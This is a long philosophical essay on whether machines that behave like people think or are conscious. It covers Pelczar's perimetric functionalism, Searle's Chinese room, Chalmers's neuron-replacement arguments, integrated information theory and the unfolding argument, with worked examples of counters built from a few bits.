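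These are arguments about evidence, and Harnad accepts that there may be more to a mind than behaviour. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) answered a similar argument by saying that the issue was what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them. He also pointed out that we credit apes and dogs with minds partly because they are made of similar stuff to us, so the polite convention may depend on more than behaviour.

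Some philosophers hold that what someone believes is exactly what an ideal interpreter, given the evidence, would conclude that they believe. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, attributes this view to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. Dennett wrote that to be a believer is just to be a system whose behaviour others can reliably predict by treating it as having beliefs and desires. He and Davidson both thought the interpreter did not need to look inside the head. Byrne notes that an interpretivist could instead let the interpreter know what is inside, for example that the supposed believer is a hollow shell controlled from Mars.

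### The causal argument

Pelczar argues directly that thought is a matter of inputs and outputs. He is concerned here with what he calls cognitive properties, such as having beliefs, having desires, being intelligent or knowing how to elude tigers. He regards beliefs and desires as things we posit to explain what people do. Behaviour is "mindlike", in his terminology, if we would normally take it as evidence of a mind. In slightly different words, his causal argument is:

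- C1. Cognitive features are whatever is primarily responsible for mindlike behaviour and dispositions.
- C2. What is primarily responsible for them is a set of input-output features of the brain.
- C3. Cognitive features are therefore input-output features of the brain.

A feature is "primarily responsible" if it is typically the immediate cause of the behaviour and directly sustains the disposition. Pelczar considers C1 a platitude. We ordinarily think that a man's belief that the key is under the mat causes him to look there, rather than merely accompanying the search. Pelczar considers C2 uncontroversial, except for some reflexes.

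C1 is a platitude only if "primarily responsible" is read fairly loosely. The man's belief about the key leads him to lift the mat only in combination with other things, such as his wish to get indoors. Common sense gives little guidance about how many steps come between the belief and the movement. If we look for the immediate cause, we find the motor neurons, or even the nerves in his arm, and nobody thinks his belief is there. So directness alone doesn't explain why we should stop at the brain's input and output surfaces.

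Dispositions raise another problem. An input-output property is largely a pattern in which certain inputs make certain outputs likely, and Pelczar agrees that in a real brain the internal wiring maintains the pattern. After receiving 1 and then 0, the flipper, the odd-or-even device with one stored bit, will report "odd" if the next digit is 0. We can explain this by the disposition it shares with the adder and the reader, or by its stored bit, which they don't share. The disposition explains why the three devices agree, and the bit explains how the flipper works. Someone who accepts C2 has already decided that explanation by disposition is the kind that matters for minds.

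Pelczar allows his side to identify a belief with an overall state of the brain, including its internal wiring, as long as the state is a belief because of its input-output properties. This makes it easier to say that beliefs cause behaviour. But the overall state has internal properties as well as input-output ones, and the argument still doesn't show that only the input-output ones make it a belief. Pelczar recognises that an opponent could reject C1 for this reason, but replies that the opponent must then explain why the internal properties are necessary.

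### The evolutionary argument

Pelczar's other argument starts from what brains evolved to do:

- E1. The main properties that evolution gave our brains are cognitive properties.
- E2. The main properties that evolution gave our brains are those by which they dispose our bodies to behave advantageously.
- E3. Cognitive properties are therefore those by which our brains dispose our bodies to behave advantageously.
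- E4. Brains dispose bodies to behave in these ways through their input-output properties.
- E5. Cognitive properties are therefore input-output properties.

The reasoning behind E2 is that genes for building a brain spread mainly by making the body behave in ways that help pass them on. Brains also control breathing and body temperature, so Pelczar offers to exclude such automatic functions from E1 and E2. Evolution favours durable and efficient brains too, but he considers this secondary because, if these had been the main pressures, life would never have got beyond hardy microbes. He supports E4 by pointing out that different wiring with the same input-output properties would have given the body the same dispositions.

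Pelczar expects E1 to meet the most resistance. A mainstream functionalist can say that cognition consists partly in how the brain guides behaviour, and Pelczar concedes that the evolutionary facts don't conclusively rule this out.

Some words for what organs do name a result, and others name the process that achieves it. Hearts evolved to pump blood, and a mechanical pump also pumps. Guts evolved to get nutrients into the blood, but a drip that delivers nutrients straight into a vein doesn't digest anything. We cannot tell from selection for advantageous behaviour whether "thinking" names a result, like "pumping", or a process, like "digesting".

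Natural selection also acted only on responses to situations that our ancestors met. Two ancestral brains that differed only in how they would have responded to a chess problem would have been equally fit. The input-output properties of a whole brain include its responses to chess problems and every other possible input, so they are much more specific than anything selection could have favoured. People's ability to learn chess probably depends partly on the internal process that evolved for other purposes.

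### What reasoning might require

Both of Pelczar's arguments leave his opponents to show that some internal feature is necessary for thought. The candidates he rejects include efficiency, not having one's responses written down in advance, and the systematic structure of reasoning, which he associates with Jerry Fodor, Zenon Pylyshyn and Martin Davies.

Suppose someone believes that the rooster is crowing, that if the rooster is crowing the sun is about to rise, and that the sun is about to rise. They have inferred the third belief only if it depends on the first two, rather than merely occurring to them afterward. Pelczar argues that one input-output state can depend on others in the same way. In a body run by spreadsheets, the dispositions that go with expecting sunrise can depend on those that go with the first two beliefs. We would find nothing resembling sentences inside the body's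 computer, but we don't find them inside a brain either.

Pelczar admits that a belief can depend on other beliefs without being inferred from them. If two beliefs caused a stroke that happened to leave a person believing that the sun was about to rise, the person would not have inferred that third belief. One possible fix is to require that anyone in the person's position who held the first two beliefs would very probably hold the third. Pelczar points out that he can use this fix as easily as a mainstream functionalist can.

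His reply works if inference requires only dependence between beliefs. An opponent could argue that inference also requires a single internal state that represents the rule about the rooster and contributes to every inference that uses the rule. A table has no such state, because it stores the consequences of the rule separately in a huge number of rows. This requirement would rule out the table but not a computer program with an explicit rule, even if the program bore little resemblance to a brain.

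Jens Kipper suggested that a system's intelligence is proportional to how much it relies on data compression. Pelczar regards compression as just another kind of efficiency, a way of saving resources. That is fair for a table that already contains every answer. But a system that has to learn from limited experience gains more from compression, because a short rule that fits past cases can also supply answers for new ones.

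### Armstrong, Lewis and a rewired brain

Pelczar's theory descends from those of the philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis. In 1968 Armstrong described mental states as states of a person "apt for the bringing about of behaviour of a certain sort". He had to mean purely physical behaviour. As Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism*, Armstrong distinguished this from "behaviour proper", which implies a relationship to the mind and would have made the definition circular.

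Lewis's definitions likewise mention inputs and outputs but contain no mental terms. A much simplified definition of pain in his style might be:

x is in pain if there are states s₁ and s₂ such that injury causes s₁, s₁ causes s₂, s₁ and s₂ together cause x to seek help, and x is in s₁.

Here s₂ plays the role of worry, but the definition doesn't use the word "worry". Pelczar classes Lewis as an input-output functionalist. This is debatable, because a definition of this form requires internal states that affect one another, and a system could produce the right outputs without having such states.

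Pelczar agrees with Armstrong and Lewis that cognitive properties are input-output properties. But Armstrong and Lewis thought it a necessary truth, knowable by reflection alone, that mental states tend to cause certain behaviour. Pelczar thinks this is at most contingently true. They also identified the relevant properties by the behaviour those properties produce, which Pelczar thinks leads to mistakes.

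Suppose surgeons disconnect the brain of Joe, a sane man, from his body and reconnect it differently, so that his body behaves insanely. Joe's brain hasn't changed, so presumably he is still sane. Yet his brain evidently already had the power to produce insane behaviour. If having that power is enough for insanity, as one reading of Armstrong has it, Joe was insane even before the operation. Every brain has countless unused powers of this kind, so this reading falsely implies that everyone has countless additional mental states.

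Lewis avoided this by considering what a brain state normally does in the population its owner belongs to. Joe's brain states normally produce sane behaviour in human beings, so he counts as sane. A paralysed person can have beliefs for the same reason. But Pelczar imagines a paralysed person who forms by chance from loose atoms and has a brain exactly like yours. This person is the only member of their population, and none of their brain states produces any behaviour, so Lewis's theory implies that they have no beliefs. Pelczar also imagines a species in which the state that works as a belief in half the members works as a desire in the other half. Lewis's theory implies that nobody in this species believes anything, because no state normally works as a belief.

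### Measuring at the brain's surface

Pelczar's alternative, perimetric functionalism, defines beliefs in terms of the brain alone. A brain's perimetric properties consist of the states of its sensory and motor neurons (or any artificial parts that replace them) at various times, together with the probability of each output state given earlier input states. On this view, to believe that voles are mammals is to have a brain with the corresponding perimetric properties. A brain would have these properties even if nothing else existed, so Joe keeps his beliefs after the operation. Paralysed people and brains in vats can also have beliefs for this reason.

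Identifying a real brain's inputs is difficult because its sensory neurons receive signals from the rest of the brain as well as from the body, and Pelczar counts only the body's contribution as input. He compares the combined effect to the shape of dough pressed by a thumb, which depends on both the thumb's push and the dough's resistance. Someone who knows the total state of the neurons can work out the body's contribution if they also know the brain's, but not from the total state alone. So even a theory on which the internal wiring doesn't matter needs some information about that wiring to determine what a brain's inputs are.

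The theory also doesn't determine which things have beliefs. Pelczar imagines an abandoned spacecraft full of living alien brains in vats, whose wiring and surfaces are unlike those of any brain we know. We could learn nothing definite about what they think by measuring their perimetric properties, because we can only compare other brains with our own. Lewis could say that a state is a belief because it normally produces the behaviour typical of belief, but Pelczar can't, and accepts this limitation to avoid Lewis's problems.

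One of the two main objections he considers involves rewiring the brain. Suppose part X of your brain is in one state whenever you believe the key is under the mat and in another whenever you believe it isn't. You currently believe it isn't. A surgeon switches X to the first state and simultaneously rewires it so that the switch doesn't affect the rest of your brain. You still tell people the key isn't there. Perimetric functionalism implies that your belief hasn't changed, but an objector may think it obviously has.

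Pelczar answers with a magnet on the end of a wooden rod. Twisting the rod spins the magnet and produces an electric field, but if the magnet comes loose, twisting the rod produces no field. Similarly, X may have accompanied the belief in every past case only because X was connected to everything else. Your own testimony can't settle the matter, because you would say the same thing either way. Even if you privately felt that your belief had changed, you might be wrong. Your brain may check its beliefs by checking X, and so be misled in the way a dashboard gauge gives a false reading when its thermometer has come away from the engine.

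The magnet example shows that past correlations don't prove that X is sufficient for the belief, but they don't prove that the surface is sufficient either, because X and the surface had always occurred together. Many mainstream functionalists could agree with Pelczar's verdict, since they identify a belief partly by what it does, and the disconnected X no longer does anything.

### The toe-stepping game

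The American philosopher Keith Gunderson objected in 1964 to judging a machine by its results alone. He imagined a game in which an interrogator puts a foot through a hole in a wall and tries to tell whether a man or a woman is stepping on it by how the step feels. A box of rocks with an electric eye then takes one player's place and drops a rock whenever a foot appears. The interrogator may be wrong as often as before, but we wouldn't conclude that rocks can do what the person did.

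Gunderson's game tests only one very simple output. *The Turing Test*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that the imitation game tests conversation on any subject, so a crude device is much less likely to succeed at it. Gunderson's more general point was that the same result can come about in different ways. He mentioned the steam drill that outlasted John Henry, the railway worker of American legend. The drill's success proved that digging tunnels doesn't require muscles, not that the drill had them.

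The box of rocks is an example of a process that doesn't qualify, but it doesn't imply that only the human process would. The steam drill could even support Turing, because it really dug. If thinking is like digging, a machine that gets the results by another method still thinks.

### The Chinese room

Searle targeted a kind of program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one example, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but the program can answer "no" because it has stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story and that it explained how people understand stories.

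Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined carrying out such a program by hand. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules, in English, for matching the symbols by their shapes. He doesn't know that the batches contain background information, a story and questions about the story, or that the symbols he passes out are answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand either.

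Searle argued that no program is sufficient for understanding, because a person could follow any proposed program without understanding. He stressed that this goes further than the claim that machines working on different principles can have the same inputs and outputs. If he is right, even a machine that ran the same program as a Chinese speaker's brain, supposing there is one, would not understand Chinese just by running it. His argument therefore does not support requiring a machine to follow the human sequence of steps.

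According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised everything and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that if something inside a person understands, the person does too. Pelczar rejects that assumption in his reply to the other main objection he considers, which he models on Searle's room. In Pelczar's version, your brain is connected to a body like that of the actor Jackie Chan. One device takes signals from the body's senses and sends signals to your brain, and another connects your brain's outputs to the body's muscles. Together, the devices have the same perimetric properties as the surface of Chan's brain. The objection is that Pelczar's view seems to imply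 that you suddenly know Chinese, although your brain hasn't changed. Pelczar replies that there are now two thinkers. One has your beliefs, some of which are now false, such as the belief that it has your body. The other has Chan's beliefs and uses your brain as its internal wiring. In the same way, the man in Searle's example might not understand Chinese while a second thinker inside him does.

Searle considered this possibility and found it absurd. He wrote that the part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that one squiggle follows another. If that were enough for understanding, he argued, there would be no principled reason to deny understanding to a stomach, which we can also describe as processing information. The stomach is a poor comparison, because it does nothing like answering unexpected questions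 about a story. Searle's better objection is that the systems reply assumes without argument that the system understands, but his own description of the Chinese-handling part likewise assumes that it knows no more than the man does.

The robot reply is to put the computer in a robot that can see, walk and hammer nails. Searle answered that the man could do this computer's job too. Some of the symbols he receives would come from a camera and some he sends out would move the robot's limbs, but they would still be meaningless shapes to him. Using a robot makes a greater difference to Pelczar's theory, perimetric functionalism. A room that exchanges written messages has far fewer inputs and outputs than a brain, so the theory doesn't imply that it shares a Chinese speaker's beliefs. According to the theory, a robot whose computer had the same perimetric properties as the speaker's brain would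 share them.

According to the brain-simulator reply, a program that reproduces every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain must understand Chinese if the speaker does. Searle replaced the program with a system of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse and a man opens and closes the valves according to a rulebook. The system produces the right Chinese answers, but Searle thinks it absurd that the man and the pipes together understand them. The pipes go through the same pattern of steps as the brain, so Searle is denying that even a faithful copy of the internal process is enough for understanding, unless it also has the right physical powers.

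John Searle argued that a machine can think only if it has causal powers equal to those of a brain. Understanding, in his view, is a biological product like milk, and simulating lactation on a computer doesn't produce milk. He allowed that Martians with brains made of different stuff might understand things, and so might an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours. But he described the necessary powers only as those that produce understanding and other mental states, so we have no way to check whether a given machine has them. The comparison with milk also assumes that thinking is unlike arithmetic, since a computer that simulates someone adding two numbers produces a real sum.

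Searle accepted that behaviour is good evidence of a mind. If a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, he wrote, it would be rational to attribute a mind to it, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He would no longer do so if he learned that a program fully explained its behaviour.

### The body controlled from Mars

Christopher Peacocke described a case closer to Block's table in 1983. A computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain. The computer stores a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do given each possible history and present stimulus, so the body always behaves as a person would. Peacocke concluded that the body has no beliefs or desires and is "just a Martian marionette".

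Byrne finds this verdict debatable, and thinks the Martians and the distance are misleading details. He argues that our opinion of the body's mental life should stay the same if the computer were small enough to fit inside the skull. Pelczar's spreadsheet example supports his point about distance. In it, before the computer takes over, the person's own brain controls the body by radio from a vat, and we have no reason to think the person has stopped believing things.

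Only the machine's use of a stored list could still justify Peacocke's verdict. If he is right, a machine doesn't have beliefs just because it can look up what a typical person would do. But his verdict wouldn't apply to a machine that worked out its responses by a method unlike ours.

### Who requires the human process

Few of these philosophers require a thinking machine to copy the way people think. Searle and Block both allowed that Martians could think even if their internal processes differed from ours. Block suspected that philosophers rejected his view partly because they wrongly took it to rule out such Martians.

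Pelczar defines mainstream functionalism in terms of detailed processing at the level of neurons, so two brains with exactly the same organisation have the same mental properties. This doesn't imply that a brain with a different organisation has different beliefs or none. No two people have their neurons connected in exactly the same way, yet many people share the belief that voles are mammals. Functionalists must therefore allow some differences in organisation, and Pelczar reports that they disagree about what kind or degree of similarity to a human brain is enough.

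Organicists require biological processes like those in our brains, so an artificial brain that follows the same steps would not be enough. But Block's recent defence of that view concerns consciousness rather than intelligence.

Researchers who want a program to explain human thought have the clearest reason to require that it use the same process people do. Searle reports that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon claimed in 1963 that the kind of cognition they attributed to computers was exactly the same as human cognition. A program that solved the same problems by different steps might still think, but it would not explain how people solve them. Psychologists call a match in procedure as well as answers strong equivalence.

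## Arguments about consciousness

Even if a machine that behaves like a person also thinks, it might not feel anything. Philosophers use the word "qualia" for the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. If two systems give the same outputs for every input, could their qualia differ, or could one of them have none?

Philosophers disagree about what consciousness depends on. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about a third accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness. About a fifth favoured dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, and about an eighth favoured the view that conscious states are identical to brain states.

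### Replacing neurons one at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argued that experience depends on a system's functional organisation, whatever its material. A system's functional organisation consists of its components, their possible states, and how each component's next state depends on the inputs and the current states of all the components. According to Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance, any system that has the same organisation as a conscious system, at a grain fine enough to determine its behavioural dispositions, has the same experiences. His examples use the level of neurons, so they preserve much more than input-output behaviour.

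Suppose surgeons replace one of your neurons with a silicon chip that responds to its neighbours exactly as the neuron did. They replace the neuron next to it, then another, until only chips remain. The result, which Chalmers calls Robot, behaves just as you would. If Robot has no experiences, yours must have disappeared during the replacements.

Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing your neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job, until the result is a machine he calls Robot. If Robot has no experiences, yours must have either disappeared all at once, when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron, or faded gradually. Chalmers thinks a sudden disappearance is very unlikely, because no known fundamental law of nature contains a jump of that kind. If your experiences faded, someone halfway through the process, whom he calls Joe, might exclaim at the bright red and yellow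 uniforms at a basketball game while experiencing only pale pink, or complain of a throbbing headache while feeling only the mildest twinge. Joe would be rational and attentive, and his brain would have the same organisation as yours, yet he would be wrong about almost everything he was feeling. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that Joe's experiences are as vivid as yours, and therefore that Robot's are too.

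Searle had suggested that the patient might instead notice they were going blind and want to cry out, but hear their own voice calmly say that they see a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's horror would be a new mental state, and that nothing in the brain could correspond to it, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway and Searle would hardly accept that the chips produce it.

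Some people are badly wrong about their own experience, such as some blind patients who insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients have impaired reasoning, whereas Joe reasons as well as you do. He accepts that a being like Joe is logically possible, and claims only that the laws of nature make one very unlikely.

A sceptic who distrusts Robot's reports can still ask why we should trust Joe's. Joe's parts pass on the same signals as yours, so he would say what you would say whether or not his experiences had faded. The argument depends on the general principle that a rational being who has experiences cannot be completely wrong about them, but all our evidence for this comes from creatures with ordinary brains.

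### Switching between two circuits

The fading argument leaves open whether Robot's experiences are the same as yours. Robot might see blue where you see red and still be right about every difference between colours. Chalmers therefore added a second argument, about "dancing qualia".

Suppose that you see red and your silicon counterpart sees blue. If surgeons replace your brain with chips a tenth at a time, at least one of the ten steps must change your experience noticeably, because ten unnoticeable changes could not turn red into blue. The brains before and after that step differ only in one circuit, made of neurons in one and chips in the other. The surgeons install the chip circuit in your head beside the neural one, with a switch that connects one or the other to the rest of your brain.

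Each time someone flips the switch, the apple on your desk goes from looking red to looking blue, or back. But the rest of your brain receives the same signals either way, so you never flinch, hesitate or remark on the change. Chalmers finds it absurd that an attentive person could fail to notice this. He adds that if we could miss such changes, they might be happening to all of us now, since the molecules in our neurons change constantly.

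Building the switch would tell us very little because, as Chalmers points out, we already know the person would report that nothing had changed. The design of the circuits guarantees this report whatever the person experiences.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, objected that if what reaches the front of the brain stays exactly the same, it is not absurd to suppose that introspection would miss a real difference in experience. This is a good objection, because introspection is itself a process in the brain and can respond only to what reaches it. The fading and dancing qualia arguments do still show that anyone who thinks silicon makes a difference to experience must accept that people could be radically mistaken about their own minds.

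### Replacing part of a brain with a table

Pelczar uses the same kind of switch to argue that input-output properties alone determine experience. He imagines Blocky, whose brain is like yours except that a workbook of spreadsheets does the job of the visual cortex. The workbook sends the rest of the brain the same signals that your visual cortex would, but it does so by looking them up. A switch exchanges the workbook for your visual cortex. In simplified form, the argument is:

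- D1. Flipping the switch doesn't change Blocky's beliefs, including his belief that his visual experience is steady.
- D2. A sane, sober person cannot believe that their experience is steady while it changes dramatically.
- D3. Flipping the switch therefore doesn't dramatically change Blocky's visual experience.
- D4. After the switch, Blocky's brain is physically just like yours was, so he now has visual experience like yours, and must have had it before.

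Pelczar extends this to the other senses and concludes that any brain with the same input-output properties as a person's would have the same experiences. On this view, even Blockhead, whose whole brain is a lookup table, would be conscious.

He identifies D1 and D2 as the controversial premises. In Blocky's case, D1 is plausible on almost any view of belief, because everything outside his visual cortex is intact and receives the usual signals. D1 is harder to defend in the move from Blocky to Blockhead, because surgeons who keep replacing regions with workbooks will eventually replace the ones that support Blocky's beliefs. After that, D1 holds only if a lookup table can have beliefs. Pelczar has argued that it can, but his arguments assume from the start that belief is a matter of inputs and outputs.

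A brain made entirely of workbooks also differs from a brain that is one table, because the workbooks would still exchange signals as the brain's regions do, while a single table would have no regions. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, similarly warns that replacing parts of a system with connected lookup tables is not the same as replacing the whole system with one big table. Pelczar's extension therefore works for someone who already accepts his account of belief, but gives a mainstream functionalist little reason to change their view.

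### Integrated information theory

According to some scientific theories, consciousness depends on wiring that behaviour doesn't reveal. The best known is integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. It starts from features that every experience seems to have and assigns each a physical counterpart. For example, the left and right halves of your visual field form one scene, so the theory requires the physical system behind the experience to be a single whole too.

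In integrated information theory, a system forms a whole if its parts affect one another in a way that separate parts could not. The system's integration is measured by how much the least damaging cut through it would weaken its effects on itself. If signals pass from A to B but never back, blocking the path from B to A makes no difference, so A and B are not integrated. The theory's measure of how much consciousness a system has, Φ (phi), depends on this kind of integration. According to the theory, then, a system whose parts are connected only in one direction cannot be conscious as a whole.

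Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, says integrated information theory explains some otherwise puzzling facts about the brain. For instance, the cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but doesn't contribute to experience, which she attributes to its modular and mainly one-way wiring.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* explains that, under the theory, a silicon chip would have the same consciousness as a brain if the two had the same causal structure. An ordinary computer that simulates the brain would not qualify, because its physical parts affect one another in a quite different pattern.

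### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The unfolding argument*, argued that no theory of this kind can be both scientific and true. Their target also included recurrent processing theory, on which consciousness requires feedback between areas of the brain. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take a network with feedback loops that a theory counts as conscious, and choose a number of time steps, T.
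2. Make a separate copy of every unit for each step. Where one unit affected another a step later, connect the first unit's copy for that step to the second unit's copy for the next. All the signals now travel forwards, so the new network has no loops.
3. For any input lasting up to T steps, both networks give the same outputs. If the original says that it sees red, so does the copy.
4. According to integrated information theory, the original is conscious and the copy is not.
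5. If reports are good evidence of experience, the copy's reports refute the theory. If they aren't, the original's reports cannot support it.

Doerig and colleagues concluded that such theories are "either false or outside the realm of science".

An unfolded brain would be large, but far smaller than a table of stored replies. If a brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and each changes state at most a thousand times a second, unfolding an hour of its activity would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ units. Doubling the time would double this number, whereas the size of a table grows exponentially with time.

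### Two ways to count eight coins

The same problem arises in circuits small enough to build on a table. In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, Hanson and Walker (2020) designed two circuits for a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight coins. Each circuit counts the coins with three bits.

| Coins received | Circuit with feedback | Circuit without feedback |
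|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 101 | 110 |
| 4 | 111 | 001 |
| 5 | 011 | 101 |
| 6 | 001 | 011 |
| 7 | 100 | 111 |

The eighth coin returns either circuit to 000, which lifts the barrier.

In the circuit without feedback, the first bit flips with every coin. The second flips if the first was 1, and the third flips if both of the others were 1. Each bit therefore depends only on itself and earlier bits. In the circuit with feedback, the first and third bits affect each other. The state 010 leads to 101 but 011 leads to 001, so the third bit helps determine the first. The state 101 leads to 111 but 001 leads to 100, so the first bit helps determine the third.

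Hanson and Walker calculated that Φ is above zero in every state of the circuit with feedback and zero in every state of the circuit without it. Both circuits have the same amount of memory, so the difference isn't due to size. Unlike a network unfolded over T steps, the circuit without feedback can count coins indefinitely.

Integrated information theorists accept that systems with the same outputs can differ in consciousness. The 2022 version of the theory assigns very different values of Φ, its measure of integrated information, to three eight-coin counters, each made of three binary units. One has a Φ of 21.01 and another has a Φ of 3.64. In the third, one unit affects the other two but they don't affect it, and the system splits into two parts that each have very little Φ. In Albantakis's words, consciousness depends on "what the system is, in causal terms, rather than what it does".

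These counters behave identically and also pass through eight internal states in the same order, so they all have the same minimal machine, the smallest machine with that behaviour. They differ only in how their parts encode and update those states. Integrated information theory is therefore stricter than the view that a mind requires the right sequence of overall states.

### What reports can test

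Hanson and Walker argue that the verdict on the theory depends on how scientists infer consciousness. If they infer it from behaviour, or from the abstract sequence of states, they must judge the two tollbooths alike, so the theory is wrong about at least one of them. If they infer it from how the bits encode the states, they are testing the theory with its own measure, so it cannot fail.

Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues, who defend integrated information theory, objected to using behaviour as the standard for consciousness. According to a summary of their reply, *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they think it is fair to use what we know about a person's internal structure when comparing that person with a black box. They accept that two systems with the same input-output function may be indistinguishable in other respects, but deny that this settles whether both are conscious.

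Albantakis similarly argues that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience. People know that they are conscious when they say so, but if the unfolded copy has no experience, nobody could make that check in the copy. On this view, scientists should test the theory on people and then apply it to other systems.

In a 2021 reply, the psychologist Marius Usher argued that the two networks are equivalent only in their fixed relations between inputs and outputs, not in the timing of their internal activity or their reactions to damage. This is true of most unfolded networks, and it would matter if timing or reactions to damage counted as part of behaviour. The problem remains because the unfolding argument concerns ordinary reports, which would still match.

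Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, responded that the theory separates consciousness from everything measurable. They argue that if the same reports occur with or without consciousness, consciousness plays no part in causing them. We would then have no reason to trust people's reports about their experience, which the theory's starting points rest on.

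That conclusion is too strong. A fire alarm may ring because of smoke or because someone presses the test button, but smoke is still the cause when there is a fire. Similarly, feedback loops might cause reports in people even if something else causes the same reports in an unfolded copy. A more serious problem for theories that tie consciousness to feedback loops is that feedback in human brains also performs useful functions, such as keeping information available over time. Evidence that people are conscious only when feedback is present would therefore also fit a theory that ties consciousness to those functions. The unfolded copy would perform the functions without the loops, but the two sides disagree about how to interpret its reports.

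### From one theory to many

Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel extended the argument beyond theories about feedback. Ganesh (2021) restates their result in *No Substitute for Functionalism*. In an experiment, researchers infer what a person is experiencing from the person's reports, while a theory predicts it from other data, such as brain activity. A substitution replaces the system being studied with one that gives the same reports but for which the theory makes an incompatible prediction. At least one of the two predictions must then conflict with what the reports imply. Kleiner and Hoel concluded that if the reports and the other data can vary independently, either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false.

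Ganesh found a gap in this reasoning. A change inside a system need not change a theory's prediction. For example, when the tollbooth has received seven coins, one circuit is in state 100 and the other in state 111. A functionalist can treat both as the state of having received seven coins and make the same prediction for each, so replacing one circuit with the other would not be a problem for the functionalist's theory.

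The two tollbooths are an easy case because their states correspond one to one. The flipper and the reader, two of the devices for telling odd from even, give the same answers but have different numbers of states. A functionalist can treat them alike only by reducing both to their minimal machine. Ganesh's reply therefore defends a functionalist who cares only about distinctions that affect later outputs, but not one who thinks the steps between input and output also matter.

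### Testing a system by changing its parts

In 2026 Kanai and Ma proposed a way to compare systems' internal processes. They had earlier identified a system's functional structure with its minimal machine, but that definition treats a brain, its unfolded copy and a lookup table as equivalent. Their new criterion also compares how each system responds when someone alters its internal parts.

They illustrate it with a machine that stores two bits, x and y, and outputs x. At each step it receives an input u and updates itself as follows:

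next x = y
next y = x ⊕ u

Here ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and 0 otherwise. An unfolded copy has a separate part for each bit at each step, such as y₁ and y₂. If both machines start with x = y = 0 and receive the inputs 1, 1, 1, an experimenter can distinguish them by holding a part at 0.

| Intervention | Output at steps 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| None, in either machine | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
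| Hold y at 0 from step 1 in the machine with loops | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Hold y₁ at 0 in the unfolded copy | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

In the machine with loops, one part plays the role of y at every step, so the experimenter has to hold only that part. In the copy, holding y₁ affects the output at step 2, but y₂ is a different part and still becomes 1, so the experimenter would have to hold y₂ as well to get the same result. A lookup table doesn't have to contain any part that works like y, so the intervention may have no counterpart in it.

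Under the new criterion, two systems match if their states, the possible interventions on them and the measurements of their parts all correspond one to one, and corresponding interventions have corresponding effects. The states must also be real divisions within the system that affect what it does, rather than labels chosen by an observer. If consciousness depends only on this structure, any system that matches a conscious one is conscious too, even if it is a computer simulation. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. They don't claim to have shown that consciousness depends on this structure, or that a lasting part such as y matters to it.

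No two real systems match exactly, so Kanai and Ma also consider approximate matches. They assume that small differences in structure produce at most proportionately small differences in consciousness. If a tiny physical difference could produce a large difference in experience, the structure being compared would have to include it.

The copy does have a counterpart for holding y fixed if holding y₁ and y₂ fixed together counts as a single intervention. Kanai and Ma say that a system's physical organisation determines which interventions are admissible, but this criterion is easier to apply to a two-bit machine than to a brain.

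They write that the unfolding argument "loses its grip" on their criterion. This is true in that the criterion distinguishes the two networks. But Doerig and colleagues never denied that the networks differ inside. They argued that no report could show that this difference affects experience, and holding a part at 0 doesn't show it either.

A change in experience without any change in how a system responds to internal interventions would count against the criterion. Such a case would be hard to establish, because any intervention that altered someone's reports would also be part of the structure, and Kanai and Ma are willing to add chemistry, electric fields or even quantum effects if these turn out to matter. The criterion is most useful for making critics of simulated consciousness say what they think a simulation lacks.

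Integrated information theorists calculate a computer's causal structure from its hardware and find that it differs from the structure of the brain the computer simulates. Kanai and Ma reply that the hardware's parts may not be the right units, since a combination of them might better reflect the system's own organisation. They also question the theory's rule that a system can be conscious at only one level of description. Without that rule, a simulated brain might be conscious at the level of the simulation, whether or not the system is conscious at the level of the chips.

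### Which theories could apply to a lookup table

Hoel asks what kind of theory could count a lookup table as conscious. He divides theories into those that use facts about a system's internal workings, those that combine such facts with behaviour, and those that use behaviour alone. A lookup table only retrieves answers, so it has almost no internal workings for a theory to use. If a theory counted the stored entries as conscious, it might have to count books as conscious too. Hoel concludes that only a behaviourist theory could apply to the table.

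He has several objections to behaviourist theories:

- Researchers normally test a theory by comparing its predictions with what someone's behaviour reveals. If the theory makes its predictions from the same behaviour, the two can never disagree, and no experiment could show that the theory is wrong.
- People can be conscious while they do very little, as in dreams or in locked-in syndrome, in which patients are awake but almost completely paralysed.
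- Stimulating someone's brain with a magnetic field can make them see colours, but overriding their speech so that they reported colours would not.
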